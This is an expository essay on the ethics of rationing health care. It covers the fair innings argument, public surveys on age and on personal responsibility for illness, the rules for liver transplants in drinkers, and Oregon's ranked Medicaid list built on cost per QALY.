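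*Fair Innings* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2025) quotes a case that the philosopher Greg Bognar devised to isolate the fair innings argument. A drug would give either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old ten more years in perfect health, and whoever doesn't get it will die shortly. Both would gain the same number of years, so anyone who chooses the 20-year-old must have a reason other than the size of the gain.

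### Age weights in the global burden of disease

Official statistics once included something close to the productivity view. The Global Burden of Disease study, which began in the early 1990s, adds up the healthy years that people lose to illness and early death. Its early editions multiplied each year by an age weight that rose from zero at birth to about 1.5 at age 25, then fell to about 0.7 by age 70. The study's designers defended this partly by arguing that children and old people depend on the adults in between.

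Under these weights a year of a baby's life counted for almost nothing, although a baby's death still counted heavily because it included the loss of the adult years that would have followed. Bognar argued in 2008 that a measure of disease burden should take no account of age, and the 2010 edition of the study dropped the weights. That seems right, because people read these figures as a description of how much health a country has lost, and few would guess that they also contain a judgement about whose health matters most.

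### Harris's threshold

Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, starts with the case against using age at all. Nobody knows when they will die, so everyone who wants to go on living has the same thing to lose, "the rest of our lives". If rescuers pass over someone with a terminal illness and six months to live, that person suffers as great an injustice as anyone else would, and perhaps a double one, since the illness was already bad luck. Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55 and asks whether the rescuers should shout "youngest first!"

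Counting years instead of people also has odd results. Extending 121,000 lives by a month each adds 121,000 months, while giving 1,000 people ten more years each adds 120,000. A health service that simply maximised life-years would have to choose the extra month for the larger group.

Yet Harris also thinks there is something unfair about a person who has had a long and happy life taking the last place on a dialysis programme from someone who has not. The fair innings argument therefore sets a threshold, for example 70 years. Everyone below it has an equal claim to reach it. Years beyond it are a bonus, which doctors may withhold if they need the resources to help someone else reach it. On this view, a doctor choosing between patients aged 30 and 40 should toss a coin, but should choose either of them over a patient of 75.

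The 30-year-old might object to the coin toss because the 40-year-old has already had ten more years. If having had more life weakens a claim at 75, it is hard to see why it shouldn't at 40. Younger patients can repeat this argument at every age, so the threshold falls towards zero and the rule becomes "always save the younger".

Harris considers a reply that compares life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, giving one runner four minutes and another three is no fairer to the first, since neither can finish. Likewise, a life that ends at 40 might be no more complete than one that ends at 30. But people value the distance they cover as well as finishing, so Harris doesn't think the comparison fully works. He settles for a vaguer rule that doctors may save the younger of two patients if no reasonable person would doubt that one is nearing old age and the other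 is not. Otherwise, they should choose at random.

### Williams's measure of a lifetime

The economist Alan Williams wanted a measure of fair innings that health services could calculate. His *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) describes the feeling that people who miss out on a normal lifespan have been "cheated", while those who exceed it are "living on borrowed time". He regarded age at death as only a first approximation, because the quality of a life matters as well as its length. Someone who has lived 70 years at a quality of 0.7 has had 49 QALYs, fewer than a 55-year-old who has been in full health throughout.

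Williams concluded that this kind of fairness requires more discrimination against elderly people than efficiency alone would. He included himself among those who would lose out. *One and done?*, a paper on repeated access to scarce treatments, quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly", especially by those who had been healthy all their lives.

If the claim depends on lifetime health, it isn't really about age. Poorer people tend to die younger and spend more of their lives ill, so the argument also gives them priority over richer people of the same age. Williams accepted this extension to social class. Mason and Towse recall that he later explored, with Aki Tsuchiya, what it would mean to discriminate by socio-economic status or gender. Women live longer than men on average, so the same reasoning would favour men, which may surprise people who like the argument when it favours the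 poor.

### The formula

Adler and colleagues express the fair innings argument with a concave function, one that rises as a person's lifetime health increases, but more and more slowly. The square root is a simple example. In Bognar's case, ten extra years are worth:

- to the 20-year-old, √30 − √20 = 5.477 − 4.472, or about 1.0
- to the 70-year-old, √80 − √70 = 8.944 − 8.367, or about 0.58

The same ten years therefore count about 1.7 times as much for the younger patient. The 70-year-old would need to gain nearly 18 years to have an equal claim.

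This version has no threshold, so it always gives some priority to the younger of two patients who would gain the same amount. Harris worried about such a rule, but the priority can be small. If patients aged 30 and 40 would each gain ten years, the 30-year-old's gain gets less than 14% more weight, and a slightly better chance of success for the 40-year-old could outweigh that.

The curve determines how much priority the young get. Economists often describe its shape with a number called γ (gamma), which measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0, every year counts the same whoever receives it. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5. At γ = 1.5, the 20-year-old's ten years would count more than five times as much as the 70-year-old's. Philosophers can argue that the curve should bend but have little to say about how much, so economists have asked the public.

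### What the surveys found

*Age in the Time of COVID-19*, an article on the ethics of using age, cites a Swedish study in which people were willing on average to sacrifice 35 seventy-year-olds to save one thirty-year-old. If the younger person could expect 50 more years and the older one 15, the difference in remaining years would justify sacrificing only a little over three older people for one younger person. The rest of the preference could reflect fair innings, productivity, or a few respondents whose very large numbers raised the average.

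British researchers have tried to measure concern about lifetime health more directly. Dolan and Tsuchiya reported in *It is the lifetime that matters* (2012) that the UK public values an extra healthy year for someone who would otherwise die at 60 more than twice as much as one for someone who would otherwise die at 70. The finding comes from a project that Dolan and colleagues described in 2008. Interviewers showed 559 people charts of how long two groups would live and asked which of two scenarios NICE should bring about. In one question, respondents as a whole considered lifespans of 70 and 56 healthy years about as good as lifespans of 64 and 58. They were willing to take almost six years from the longer-lived group to give the other group about two.

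The size of the weight depended heavily on the question. Dolan and colleagues used the answers to calculate how much more health was worth when it went to people who would live to 60 rather than 70, averaged over the years needed to close the gap. The question about 70 and 56 years gave 61%, while three similar questions to the same people gave 21%, 38% and 13%. A fuller model, which also used questions about illness and childhood, gave 57%. This average is consistent with "more than twice" because the weight is largest for the first year, which counts about 2.5 times as much in the fuller model, and shrinks as the lifespans become more equal.

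Adler and colleagues put questions like Bognar's to 2,011 people in France in January 2022. Respondents had to choose between two patients who would die immediately without treatment, or say that they had no preference. The questionnaire told them that both patients had enjoyed life so far, had the same income and would spend any extra years in good health. In five of the questions the patients were 40 and 60, and the 60-year-old would gain 20 years:

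| Years the 40-year-old would gain | Chose the 40-year-old | No preference | Chose the 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 49.7% | 35.4% | 14.9% |
| 20 | 41.4% | 35.0% | 23.7% |
| 10 | 30.4% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 33.0% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 28.8% | 53.6% |

When both patients would gain 20 years, the younger one was the most popular choice but did not have a majority. Support for the younger patient rose to 56.2% when the patients were 60 and 80. Some respondents may have felt that the 80-year-old had already had a fair innings, as Harris's threshold implies. Others may have doubted that the years from 80 to 100 would be as good as described in the questionnaire.

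Only 517 respondents, about a quarter, followed a fair innings pattern across all five questions, and 44 consistently chose whoever would gain more years. Another 397 had no preference in any of the five, including the question in which treating the 40-year-old would produce lifespans of 80 and 60, while treating the 60-year-old would produce lifespans of 40 and 80. Almost any way of adding up lifetimes favours the first result. The survey did not distinguish between respondents in this group who objected to ranking patients and those who were unsure, which Adler and colleagues regard as a flaw.

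Self-interest explains only some of the answers. Respondents over 35 were less likely than younger ones to follow the fair innings pattern, but those aged 35 to 64 were also less likely to favour the older patient consistently and more likely to have no preference.

Robson, O'Donnell and colleagues, in *A Fair Innings?*, found much more support for the fair innings principle than the French survey did. They asked 230 members of the UK public to each make 90 choices about how to divide a limited budget of health, and report "overwhelming support" for the principle, broadly defined. Curves that flatten gradually fit the choices better than a threshold at which people's priority suddenly drops. Most people seem to have applied something closer to Williams's formula than to Harris's threshold at 70.

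### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys differ on how strong the preference is, as well as on how many people hold it. Adler and colleagues put the median γ in France at roughly 1.5, though they warn that the many "no preference" answers make it hard to estimate. At that value, an extra year for someone who would die at 60 is worth about 26% more than an extra year for someone who would die at 70. γ would have to be about 4.5 for it to be worth twice as much.

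National differences might explain some of the gap, but the tasks were also very different. The British respondents in the 2008 project compared the lifespans of whole groups, and making those lifespans more equal did not require them to let a particular patient die. Participants in Robson and colleagues' experiment could give one side more health without giving it everything. The French respondents were asked about two patients when only one could be treated. Someone might want life expectancy to be more equal across the country and still refuse to choose between a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old in a hospital. A health service that wants to weight its spending could reasonably rely more on the British questions, while the French ones are closer to the choice a doctor faces when only one machine is free.

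People seem to agree most about children. In the early stages of the British project, participants thought age was important but reached no real consensus on when it should affect policy, except in choices between children and adults. The main survey then put the value of a healthy year before age 18 at 1.83 times that of a healthy adult year.

This preference concerns the stage of life at which health occurs, whereas the fair innings argument concerns how much health a person has already had. The two are hard to separate in practice. In an example from Dolan and colleagues, doubling the value of childhood years means that the same answer implies almost 50% more aversion to inequality. A rule-maker who took a childhood weight from one survey and a fair innings weight from another could easily count the same preference twice.

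### Is it ageism?

Critics of the fair innings argument object that it treats people worse for something they cannot change. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, describes the argument as an attempt to justify ageism on egalitarian grounds. The usual reply is that age differs from race or sex because everyone who is old was once young. *Systemising triage*, a review of COVID-19 guidelines, gives this reply to the charge of discrimination, though the guidelines it reviewed differed on whether age could break a tie. If a rule favouring the young applies throughout everyone's life, each person benefits from it when young and is disadvantaged by it when old.

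Norman Daniels, whose conditions for a fair process NICE adopted, built a fuller defence on this idea. Brauer (2008) explains in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health* that Daniels separates fairness between age groups from fairness between generations. A prudent person spreading a fixed amount of care over a whole life might choose more in youth and less in old age. Treating age groups unequally can then be fair, as long as each generation gets roughly the same return on what it contributes.

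The condition about generations would be hard for any real health service to meet. People who are 75 on the day the rule begins would lose priority without having benefited from it when they were young. A government could phase the rule in over several decades, but few governments could bind their successors for that long. The reply also offers little to someone who was in poor health when young.

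Bognar and Davies (2023) both develop this last point in *Healthcare Priorities*. Bognar argues that age is only an indicator of something else in the most promising versions of the fair innings argument. Davies points out that old people have had very different lives, partly because of injustices of class, race, gender and disability. Some 75-year-olds have had decades of illness and poverty, so fairness cannot justify giving low priority to the old as a group. But people who die in childhood are always among the worst off, and Davies thinks there may be a case for giving children priority without ranking adults by age.

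This objection seems stronger than the charge of ageism, because it starts from the fairness principle and shows that date of birth is a poor way to apply it. Williams's lifetime QALYs would be more accurate, but to use them a hospital would need to know how healthy each patient had been since birth. A rule that gives children priority needs only a date of birth, and it fits the survey evidence better than a rule that ranks all adults.

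### The Citizens Council's answer

NICE asked its Citizens Council in May 2003 whether a person's age should ever affect how the NHS uses treatments. About half the members thought it should in some circumstances. Some thought it never should, and others would not answer yes or no because they feared any exception would become an excuse to withhold treatment. According to a July report in HSJ (2003), a magazine for health service managers, the Council's interim paper found "few black or white answers".

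The Council asked NICE to clarify the question, and in November it considered whether NICE should be more generous to some age groups when judging value for money. All the members now agreed that age mattered in some circumstances (NICE Citizens Council, 2003). Their separate votes correspond almost exactly to the three reasons for favouring the young. Twenty-two members accepted using age as an indicator of risk, and 25 wanted NICE to be more generous to age groups that were more likely to benefit. Twenty-two rejected extra generosity based on people's social roles at different ages. Twenty-one rejected extra generosity based on how much chance people had had to experience life, which is the fair innings argument.

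The Council's answer is closer to what the public tells survey researchers than it seems. In the French question where patients of 40 and 60 would both gain 20 years, almost 59% of respondents did not choose the younger one. If Adler and colleagues had asked for a yes-or-no vote on favouring the young, the proposal might well have lost there too. The Council was also voting on a policy for the whole NHS, where the possible misuse of a rule matters more than in a choice between two imaginary patients.

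Deliberation may also have made a difference. Jansen and colleagues found that participants in the Dutch forum gave more developed arguments against using age after their three weekends. One argued, much as Harris does, that age is no use for predicting how long a person has left, since anyone's life may end at any time. But another accepted that the higher risks of some treatments in old age could justify not paying for them.

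NICE took much the same position as its Council. Its draft guidance on social value judgements allowed committees to consider age only as an indicator of benefit or risk. Charities for older people objected even to this. Philip Hurst of Age Concern told Community Care, a social work magazine, that NICE was assuming "people of a certain age have the same characteristics". A fit 80-year-old may well tolerate an operation better than a frail 65-year-old, and a doctor who can test for frailty has little need to go by age.

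## Reading the answers on personal responsibility for illness

Many survey respondents think patients choose to smoke, drink or take drugs, and they give those patients lower priority. They may blame the patients for causing their illness, or they may only expect treatment to work less well for someone who goes back to drinking. A health system designed to get the most benefit from each donated liver could take expected results into account without judging anyone's character, but acting on blame would mean deciding what patients deserve.

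### How large the penalty is

In April 1997, interviewers asked 1,000 people in the UK to choose which four of eight patients should receive a donor liver (Neuberger, Adams and colleagues, 1998, *Assessing priorities for allocation of donor liver grafts*). The cases were based on real patients, and respondents were told that each had a good chance of living normally for at least ten more years unless the description said otherwise. One patient was a 45-year-old garage owner with two young children who had drunk heavily since he was 18. Another was a man serving a long prison sentence for a violent assault. The public, family doctors and gastroenterologists all gave both men low priority, and respondents most often named these two as least deserving of a liver.

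Members of the public were less hard on drinkers when they chose among general criteria than when they chose among patients. Their top three criteria were age, the likely outcome and time on the waiting list, while the gastroenterologists' top three included alcohol. A survey limited to general criteria would have missed much of the public's reluctance to treat the garage owner.

For Singh, Longworth and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring what lies behind public preferences for avoiding health losses*, 1,030 people in the UK compared pairs of prevention programmes in a person trade-off. Every programme cost £200,000 and spared 1,000 people three months of moderate ill health, so only the cause of the harm differed. Most questions compared a programme against genetic disorders with one against something else:

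| Alternative to preventing genetic disorders | Preferred the genetic programme | Equal | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports injuries | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Lifestyle-related disease | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Injuries to NHS staff | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| Medication errors | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| Hospital infections | 19% | 39% | 42% |

A quarter of respondents wanted the NHS always to put genetic disorders before lifestyle-related disease, no matter how many more people the lifestyle programme would help. Responsibility could also strengthen a patient's claim when it lay with the NHS. People who put hospital infections first often wrote that the NHS had caused the harm and had a duty of care.

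*Value judgment of new medical treatments* (Nicolet, van Asselt and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,253 members of the public in the Netherlands which of two patients should receive a new treatment. In its discrete choice model, an unhealthy lifestyle as the cause of illness lowered a patient's score by 0.65, about as much as being 75 instead of 25 (0.67). The model predicts that about 66% of people would choose a patient who fell ill through an accident or genetics over an otherwise identical patient who fell ill through an unhealthy lifestyle. Gaining ten years of life instead of two raised the score by 0.64, so a patient with an unhealthy lifestyle who would gain ten years ranked about level with a blameless one who would gain two. A separate sample of 1,389 people who were ill made the same trade-off.

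If ten years for one patient are worth two for another, each of the ten years has a weight of 0.2. The penalty in Dolan and colleagues' British survey was much milder, with weights between about 0.80 and 0.92. The British respondents compared groups, while the Dutch ones chose between individuals, some of whom were shown with a picture of smoking or excess weight. Nicolet and colleagues think these pictures may have attracted extra attention. A penalty appears in all the surveys, but a rule-maker could not responsibly take its size from any of them.

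### Which behaviours, and whose answers

Many people would penalise extreme sports as well as vices. Winkelhage and Diederich (2012), in *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources*, cite a German national survey in which 76% supported higher medical charges for drug users, 74% for extreme athletes, 71% for heavy drinkers and 68% for smokers. They also cite another researcher's national survey, in which only 3% considered health behaviour important in allocating medical services.

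Everett, Maslen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 428 doctors in the UK and 1,141 in Norway for *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility*. Majorities in both countries would lower a patient's priority for smoking, excessive drinking or drug abuse, but not for risky sports, poor diet or lack of exercise. Most opposed charging patients more for illnesses they were responsible for. Among Norwegian doctors, support for considering smoking when setting priority rose from 44% in 2010 to 60% in 2019.

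How much control a patient had does not fully explain the public's answers either. Sylvester and Haeder (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, asked 4,177 Americans about four people who needed transplants. According to Texas A&M's *Does Someone With Alcohol Use Disorder Deserve A New Liver?* (2025), support was generally highest for a coal miner with black lung disease, followed by a man with a genetic kidney condition, an unvaccinated COVID-19 patient and a person with alcohol use disorder. The miner generally ranked above the kidney patient even though he had some choice about his job and the kidney patient had none about his genes. Respondents may have thought the miner had earned a transplant through a lifetime of hard work, or blamed his employer. The comparison is loose because the miner and the COVID-19 patient needed lungs, while the other two needed a kidney and a liver.

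The answers also vary with education. Winkelhage and Diederich had 120 people in Bremen rank 16 imaginary patients. A healthy lifestyle moved a patient up by more than two and a half places among people with vocational training, final school examinations or a degree, but made almost no difference among the 28 people with less education. Winkelhage and Diederich suggest that people who succeed in education come to believe that achievement should be rewarded. Alternatively, people with less education may know more smokers and heavy drinkers and find it harder to condemn them. The groups were small, but a panel made up mostly of graduates could well recommend a harsher rule for patients with unhealthy lifestyles.

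### Separating blame from prognosis

Suppose a heavy drinker has a 60% chance of surviving five years with a new liver, and another patient has an 80% chance. Someone who chooses the second patient may blame the drinker or may just want the liver to do the most good. If researchers set both chances at 80%, prognosis can no longer explain the choice. If the drinker's chance is 90%, anyone who still prefers the other patient is giving up expected survival. Researchers can also vary the cause by describing one smoker whose habit destroyed his lungs and another who needs new lungs because of an inherited disease.

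In *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation*, Ubel, Baron and Asch (1999) gave 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia questionnaires that varied patients' prognosis and whether their behaviour had caused their heart failure. The jurors gave fewer hearts to people who injected drugs than to smokers or people who ate fatty food against medical advice, even when the drug users had better prospects. Prognosis influenced their choices, but whether the behaviour had caused the heart failure made no significant difference. Ubel and his co-authors concluded that many people simply consider such patients less worthy, apart from their prognosis or any blame for their illness.

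In a second experiment, *Allocation of transplantable organs*, Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001) asked jurors to divide 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients, one of which had a history of drinking or smoking and a worse prognosis. That group received 33% of the organs on average. It received significantly fewer when the behaviour had caused the organ failure than when it had only worsened the prognosis. People who had never smoked penalised the group most, and current smokers penalised it least. The two experiments conflict on whether causing the illness matters, but prognosis does not explain the whole penalty in either.

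Everett and colleagues tried to separate the motives among doctors. In one case, doctors chose who should get a liver: a man with alcoholic cirrhosis who had been sober for a year, or a patient who had waited just as long but whose cirrhosis had another cause. Half the Norwegian doctors and 37% of the British ones chose the second patient, while 1% and 4% chose the first. The rest would toss a coin or did not know. Everett and colleagues attribute the preference to responsibility, because both patients could expect to do well. But some doctors may have expected the first patient to relapse. Also, only 6% of the British doctors invited took part.

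People who are told that two prognoses are equal may not believe it. In Singh and colleagues' survey, some respondents wrote comments disputing that the programmes had equal costs and benefits. Excluding them lowered the share preferring the genetic programme to the lifestyle one only from 61% to 59%. Most of those who preferred the genetic programme wrote that people with lifestyle diseases had made their own choices. Such views can soften, as they did for many participants in the York discussion groups.

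### The case for counting responsibility

Luck egalitarians hold that society should compensate people for bad luck but not necessarily for the results of their own choices. On this view, someone with an inherited liver disease has a stronger claim to a transplant than someone who knew the risks of drinking and could have stopped. The principle can also apply to choices unrelated to illness. *Priority to Organ Donors* (Albertsen, 2017) considers it as a justification for giving registered donors priority when they need an organ themselves, as Israel does.

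Moss and Siegler's *Should alcoholics compete equally for liver transplantation?* (1991) makes a more careful case than most. It proposes lower priority for patients whose liver failure results from not getting treatment for alcoholism, so it does not have to assume that anyone chooses to be an alcoholic. It also warns that the public might stop supporting transplantation if patients with alcohol-related disease received more than half the livers.

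One reply is that addiction is itself an illness. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes it as a treatable condition caused by genetic and other factors largely beyond the patient's control. Addiction can also keep people from seeking treatment, which weakens Moss and Siegler's version of the argument. Poverty limits choice too, and a penalty for unhealthy behaviour would fall most heavily on disadvantaged people. A luck egalitarian can accept both points and excuse choices that bad luck has shaped, but a hospital would then have to investigate each patient's life.

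A health service that held patients responsible for their illness would have to prove what caused it. Drinking raises the risk of liver disease, but genes contribute as well, and statistics about drinkers cannot show that a particular patient would otherwise have stayed healthy. Doctors would need to judge how much the patient had known and how hard they had tried to stop, and patients would have a strong reason to lie. These practical objections seem decisive even for someone who accepts the principle. Luck egalitarians have a further reason to hesitate, because if two people drink equally heavily and only one develops cirrhosis, the difference between them is luck. A tax on alcohol charges both for the risk, and Everett and colleagues suggest that taxing unhealthy behaviour could be fairer than charging for treatment.

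### What official rules allow

Official bodies mostly reject blame as a criterion for rationing care but allow prognosis to be considered. The American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), part of its ethics code, rules out "patient contribution to illness" and social worth as criteria but allows doctors to consider the likelihood and duration of benefit. NICE's 2008 social value judgements similarly told committees not to deny care because patients' behaviour might have caused their condition, but let them consider behaviour that was likely to continue and make treatment less effective. NICE still does not give such patients a weaker claim to care. Norwegian government committees considered and rejected responsibility as a criterion in 1997 and 2014.

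Local practice can be stricter. Everett and colleagues cite a 2016 Royal College of Surgeons report, which found that more than a third of the groups that bought local health services in England denied or delayed routine surgery, such as hip replacements, until patients stopped smoking or lost weight. This went against national clinical guidance. The groups could have defended these limits by citing surgical risk, but the limits may feel like punishment to a patient waiting in pain.

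The rules on alcohol and liver transplants have the same ambiguity. In 1990, the agency that ran Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, recommended covering transplants for abstinent patients with alcoholic cirrhosis. Many American centres came to require six months without alcohol, which can be a test of whether a patient will relapse or a kind of penance. Some centres have since dropped the requirement, and Brundage, Baimaji and colleagues (2025), in *Early Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease and Desire to Donate*, note favourable results from transplants done without that wait. *Public and professional attitudes to transplanting alcoholic patients* (2007) reported that patients with alcoholic liver disease do at least as well as other recipients. If so, prognosis cannot justify giving the whole group lower priority, though it may count against a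 patient who is very likely to relapse. Under British guidelines, teams should select patients who are unlikely to return to damaging drinking, and Australian guidelines exclude those at high risk of behaviour that could endanger the organ.

So far, little evidence supports Moss and Siegler's worry about public support. Brundage and colleagues told 2,032 Americans about transplants before six months of abstinence, and 61.0% agreed with the practice. Of those who were already donors, 82.9% said afterwards that they wanted to donate. Losing the other 17% would be serious, but the survey cannot show how many of them had doubts beforehand. Most people can support these transplants even though drinkers rank low in other surveys, because someone can accept that a drinker should be eligible for a liver and still want another patient to get it first.

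### Predicting what patients will do

Even a transplant team that looks only at prognosis has to consider behaviour, because a patient who stops taking anti-rejection drugs may lose the organ. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, asked 172 UK adults which factors should affect a patient's priority for a liver. Most would give priority to patients predicted to take their medication more reliably (78.6%) or to drink less alcohol (76.5%). Few would do so for lower predicted criminality (24.7%) or a greater predicted contribution to society (21.2%).

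These respondents seem willing to judge patients on behaviour that affects how long the liver will last, but not on their general worth. Neuberger and colleagues' respondents had given the prisoner low priority, so people may apply this distinction less strictly when they read about a particular criminal. The distinction doesn't rule out blame, since most of the 2025 respondents also wanted to favour patients who had drunk less in the past.

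The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a case. In both, an AI system that was right 90% of the time predicted that patient X was twice as likely as patient Y to reject a new liver and lose it within six months. When the reason was X's immune system, 91.9% agreed that Y should come first, compared with 69.8% when the reason was that X was less likely to take the medication. If only prognosis mattered, the two figures should have been about the same. If people had blamed X for the expected lapse, agreement should have been higher in the medication version, but it was lower.

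Respondents may have thought it unfair to penalise X for something X had not yet done. A patient who dies without a transplant cannot prove the prediction wrong. Or they may have doubted that anyone can predict behaviour so accurately. The wording gave them some reason for doubt, because the system used a genetic test to predict whether X would take pills.

Real predictions are also much less accurate than the one in the survey. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite an early AI model for predicting harmful drinking after a transplant, which scored 0.692, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They point out that the formula many countries use to predict who will die on the waiting list scores only about 0.7, and they conclude that transplant services should treat both kinds of prediction alike. Services may already be using predictions of behaviour to some extent without meaning to. The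 formula the UK has used to allocate livers since 2018 includes whether a patient has hepatitis C, which directly affects the prognosis but can also be a sign that the patient has injected drugs.

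## Turning survey answers into a ranked list: Oregon

In 1987 the Oregon legislature stopped covering organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance program for poorer Americans. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant and died amid heavy publicity. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) traces the state's ranked list of treatments to this case and to John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate.

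A state that is short of money can remove people from Medicaid, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. Kitzhaber thought that removing people was the worst option and that low fees already led many doctors to turn Medicaid patients away. A 1989 law therefore extended Medicaid from 57% of people below the federal poverty line to all of them, and covered a narrower set of treatments to help pay for it. An independent commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list the state could afford to go, but could not change the order.

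Critics objected that only poor people would go without the treatments that weren't covered. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the scheme for the state, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the planners had expected the list to set a minimum for all Oregonians. In practice, Oregon applied it only to Medicaid and a related children's programme. Most of the citizens who helped shape the list would therefore never have their own care limited by it, which weakens the comparison with members of an insurance scheme.

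### Hearings, meetings and a telephone survey

The commission had 11 members: five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four health care consumers. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, evaluated its work in May 1992. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) presented that evaluation to Oregon legislators who were considering a ban on using QALYs in the ranking.

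About 275 people spoke at 12 public hearings, often on behalf of a particular service such as organ transplants. Another thousand or so attended 47 community meetings, where volunteers showed slides, handed out a questionnaire and led a discussion. Participants all agreed that preventive care was essential. They also valued quality of life, independence and treatments that help many people, and some wanted to give lower priority to lifestyle-related illnesses. Many objected to ranking at all because they thought everyone should have equal access to care.

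About two-thirds of those at the meetings worked in health care. Bodenheimer reports that two-thirds were college graduates and only 5% were on Medicaid. Groups representing Medicaid patients did take an active part in the wider process. Health workers may know more about what treatments achieve, but they also earn their living by providing them. To learn what poor patients would give up, the organizers needed more of those patients at the meetings.

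The telephone survey reached a more representative sample. Interviewers asked 1,001 residents to imagine having various problems permanently and to rate each from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). The commission subtracted each rating from the person's rating for the best possible health, divided by 100 and averaged the results:

| Problem | Average loss of health (death = 1) |
|---|---|
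| In bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 |
| Trouble with drugs or alcohol | 0.455 |
| Using a walker or wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 |
| Bad burn over large areas of the body | 0.372 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 |
| Overweight, or acne on the face | 0.215 |
| Wearing glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 |

These numbers look odd even before they go into a formula. Respondents rated stomach trouble almost as bad as a severe burn, perhaps because they had to imagine it lasting forever. If wearing glasses takes away 0.055 of a person's health, freeing 18 people from glasses for a year does about as much good as giving one person a year of healthy life.

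OTA's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992) found that 38% of respondents gave at least one illogical answer, such as rating a health problem as better than having no problems. The commission kept these answers so that the sample would still represent the state. When OTA corrected for them, only 49 of the 709 items on a later version of the list moved by ten or more places, and none crossed the line between covered and uncovered care. The exaggerated weights for minor problems probably distorted the list more.

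### The first formula

The commission first ranked pairs, each consisting of a condition and a treatment, by the cost of adding one QALY:

cost per QALY = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Groups of doctors and other practitioners estimated how patients would be doing after five years with and without treatment, and the survey supplied the value of each outcome. OTA worked through the example of surgery for chronic middle-ear inflammation:

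| Outcome after five years | Value | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Trouble learning or thinking, and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| **Average value** | | **0.721** | **0.962** |

The third value is 1 minus the survey's weights for trouble thinking (0.367) and limited recreation (0.062). Surgery raises the average by 0.241. The commission assumed that this gain would last 69 years, until the patient reached 75, for a total of 16.63 QALYs. The surgery costs $1,500, or about $90 per QALY.

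More than half the gain comes from the practitioners' estimate that 15% of untreated patients would die within five years, which seems very high for an ear condition. If instead 1% would die without surgery and the other 14% would be in full health, the gain would fall to about 0.10 and the cost per QALY would rise to about $215. An error in one estimate could therefore move a treatment far up or down the list.

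### Why the first list failed

The commission produced its first list in May 1990 and soon rejected it. DiPrete and Coffman recall that treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. In *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, Baron and Ubel (2001) note that dental caps ranked about the same as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb. Both conditions can be fatal without surgery.

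Such rankings order treatments by their cost per QALY. In an example from Baron and Ubel, treatment A costs $100 and produces 0.01 QALY, while treatment B costs $10,000 and produces one QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so they rank equally. Treating one patient with B costs as much as treating 100 with A, but a reader of the list sees only a trivial treatment ranked beside an important one.

David Hadorn, a health policy researcher, concluded that the method itself was at fault. People want life-saving treatment to come first, in line with the rule of rescue, and a cost-effectiveness ranking gives that wish no special weight. On this view, Oregonians would also have rejected a list based on better data.

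David Eddy, a physician, replied in *Oregon's Methods: Did Cost-effectiveness Analysis Fail?* that the fault lay with errors in the data and in how the commission applied the method. There were many such errors. The commission put each treatment's cost into one of 14 ranges and used the midpoint. It also grouped together patients with very different prospects, and the practitioners' estimates sometimes conflicted with published studies. Such errors especially affect the ranking of treatments with small benefits. If the true benefit of treatment A were 0.002 of a QALY instead of 0.01, its cost per QALY would be $50,000 and it would rank far below B.

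Survey respondents seem to exaggerate minor problems. Baron and Ubel mention people who gave a score of 92 out of 100, where 0 is death, to a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurts mildly about once a month. That score implies that the cyst is about a twelfth as bad as death.

Baron and Ubel also tested whether people would accept a ranking based on their own judgements. They asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showed each person the resulting list. Forty-seven wanted to change their list. They tended to move expensive treatments up, but the tendency was weak (the average correlation was 0.11). Baron and Ubel think people looking at a list focus on how much each patient benefits and neglect the cost. If so, some objections to Oregon's list may have been mistakes. But someone who believed in the rule of rescue might have made the same changes, so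 the experiment does not refute Hadorn.

Hadorn and Eddy could both be partly right. Correcting the value of a dental cap would have removed some of the absurdities, but it would not have persuaded someone who thinks no number of dental caps is worth a death from appendicitis.

### Categories and hand adjustments

For its second attempt, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life came last. To set the order, each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who might need it and whether it was essential to basic care. The commissioners then compared scores, discussed them and scored again.

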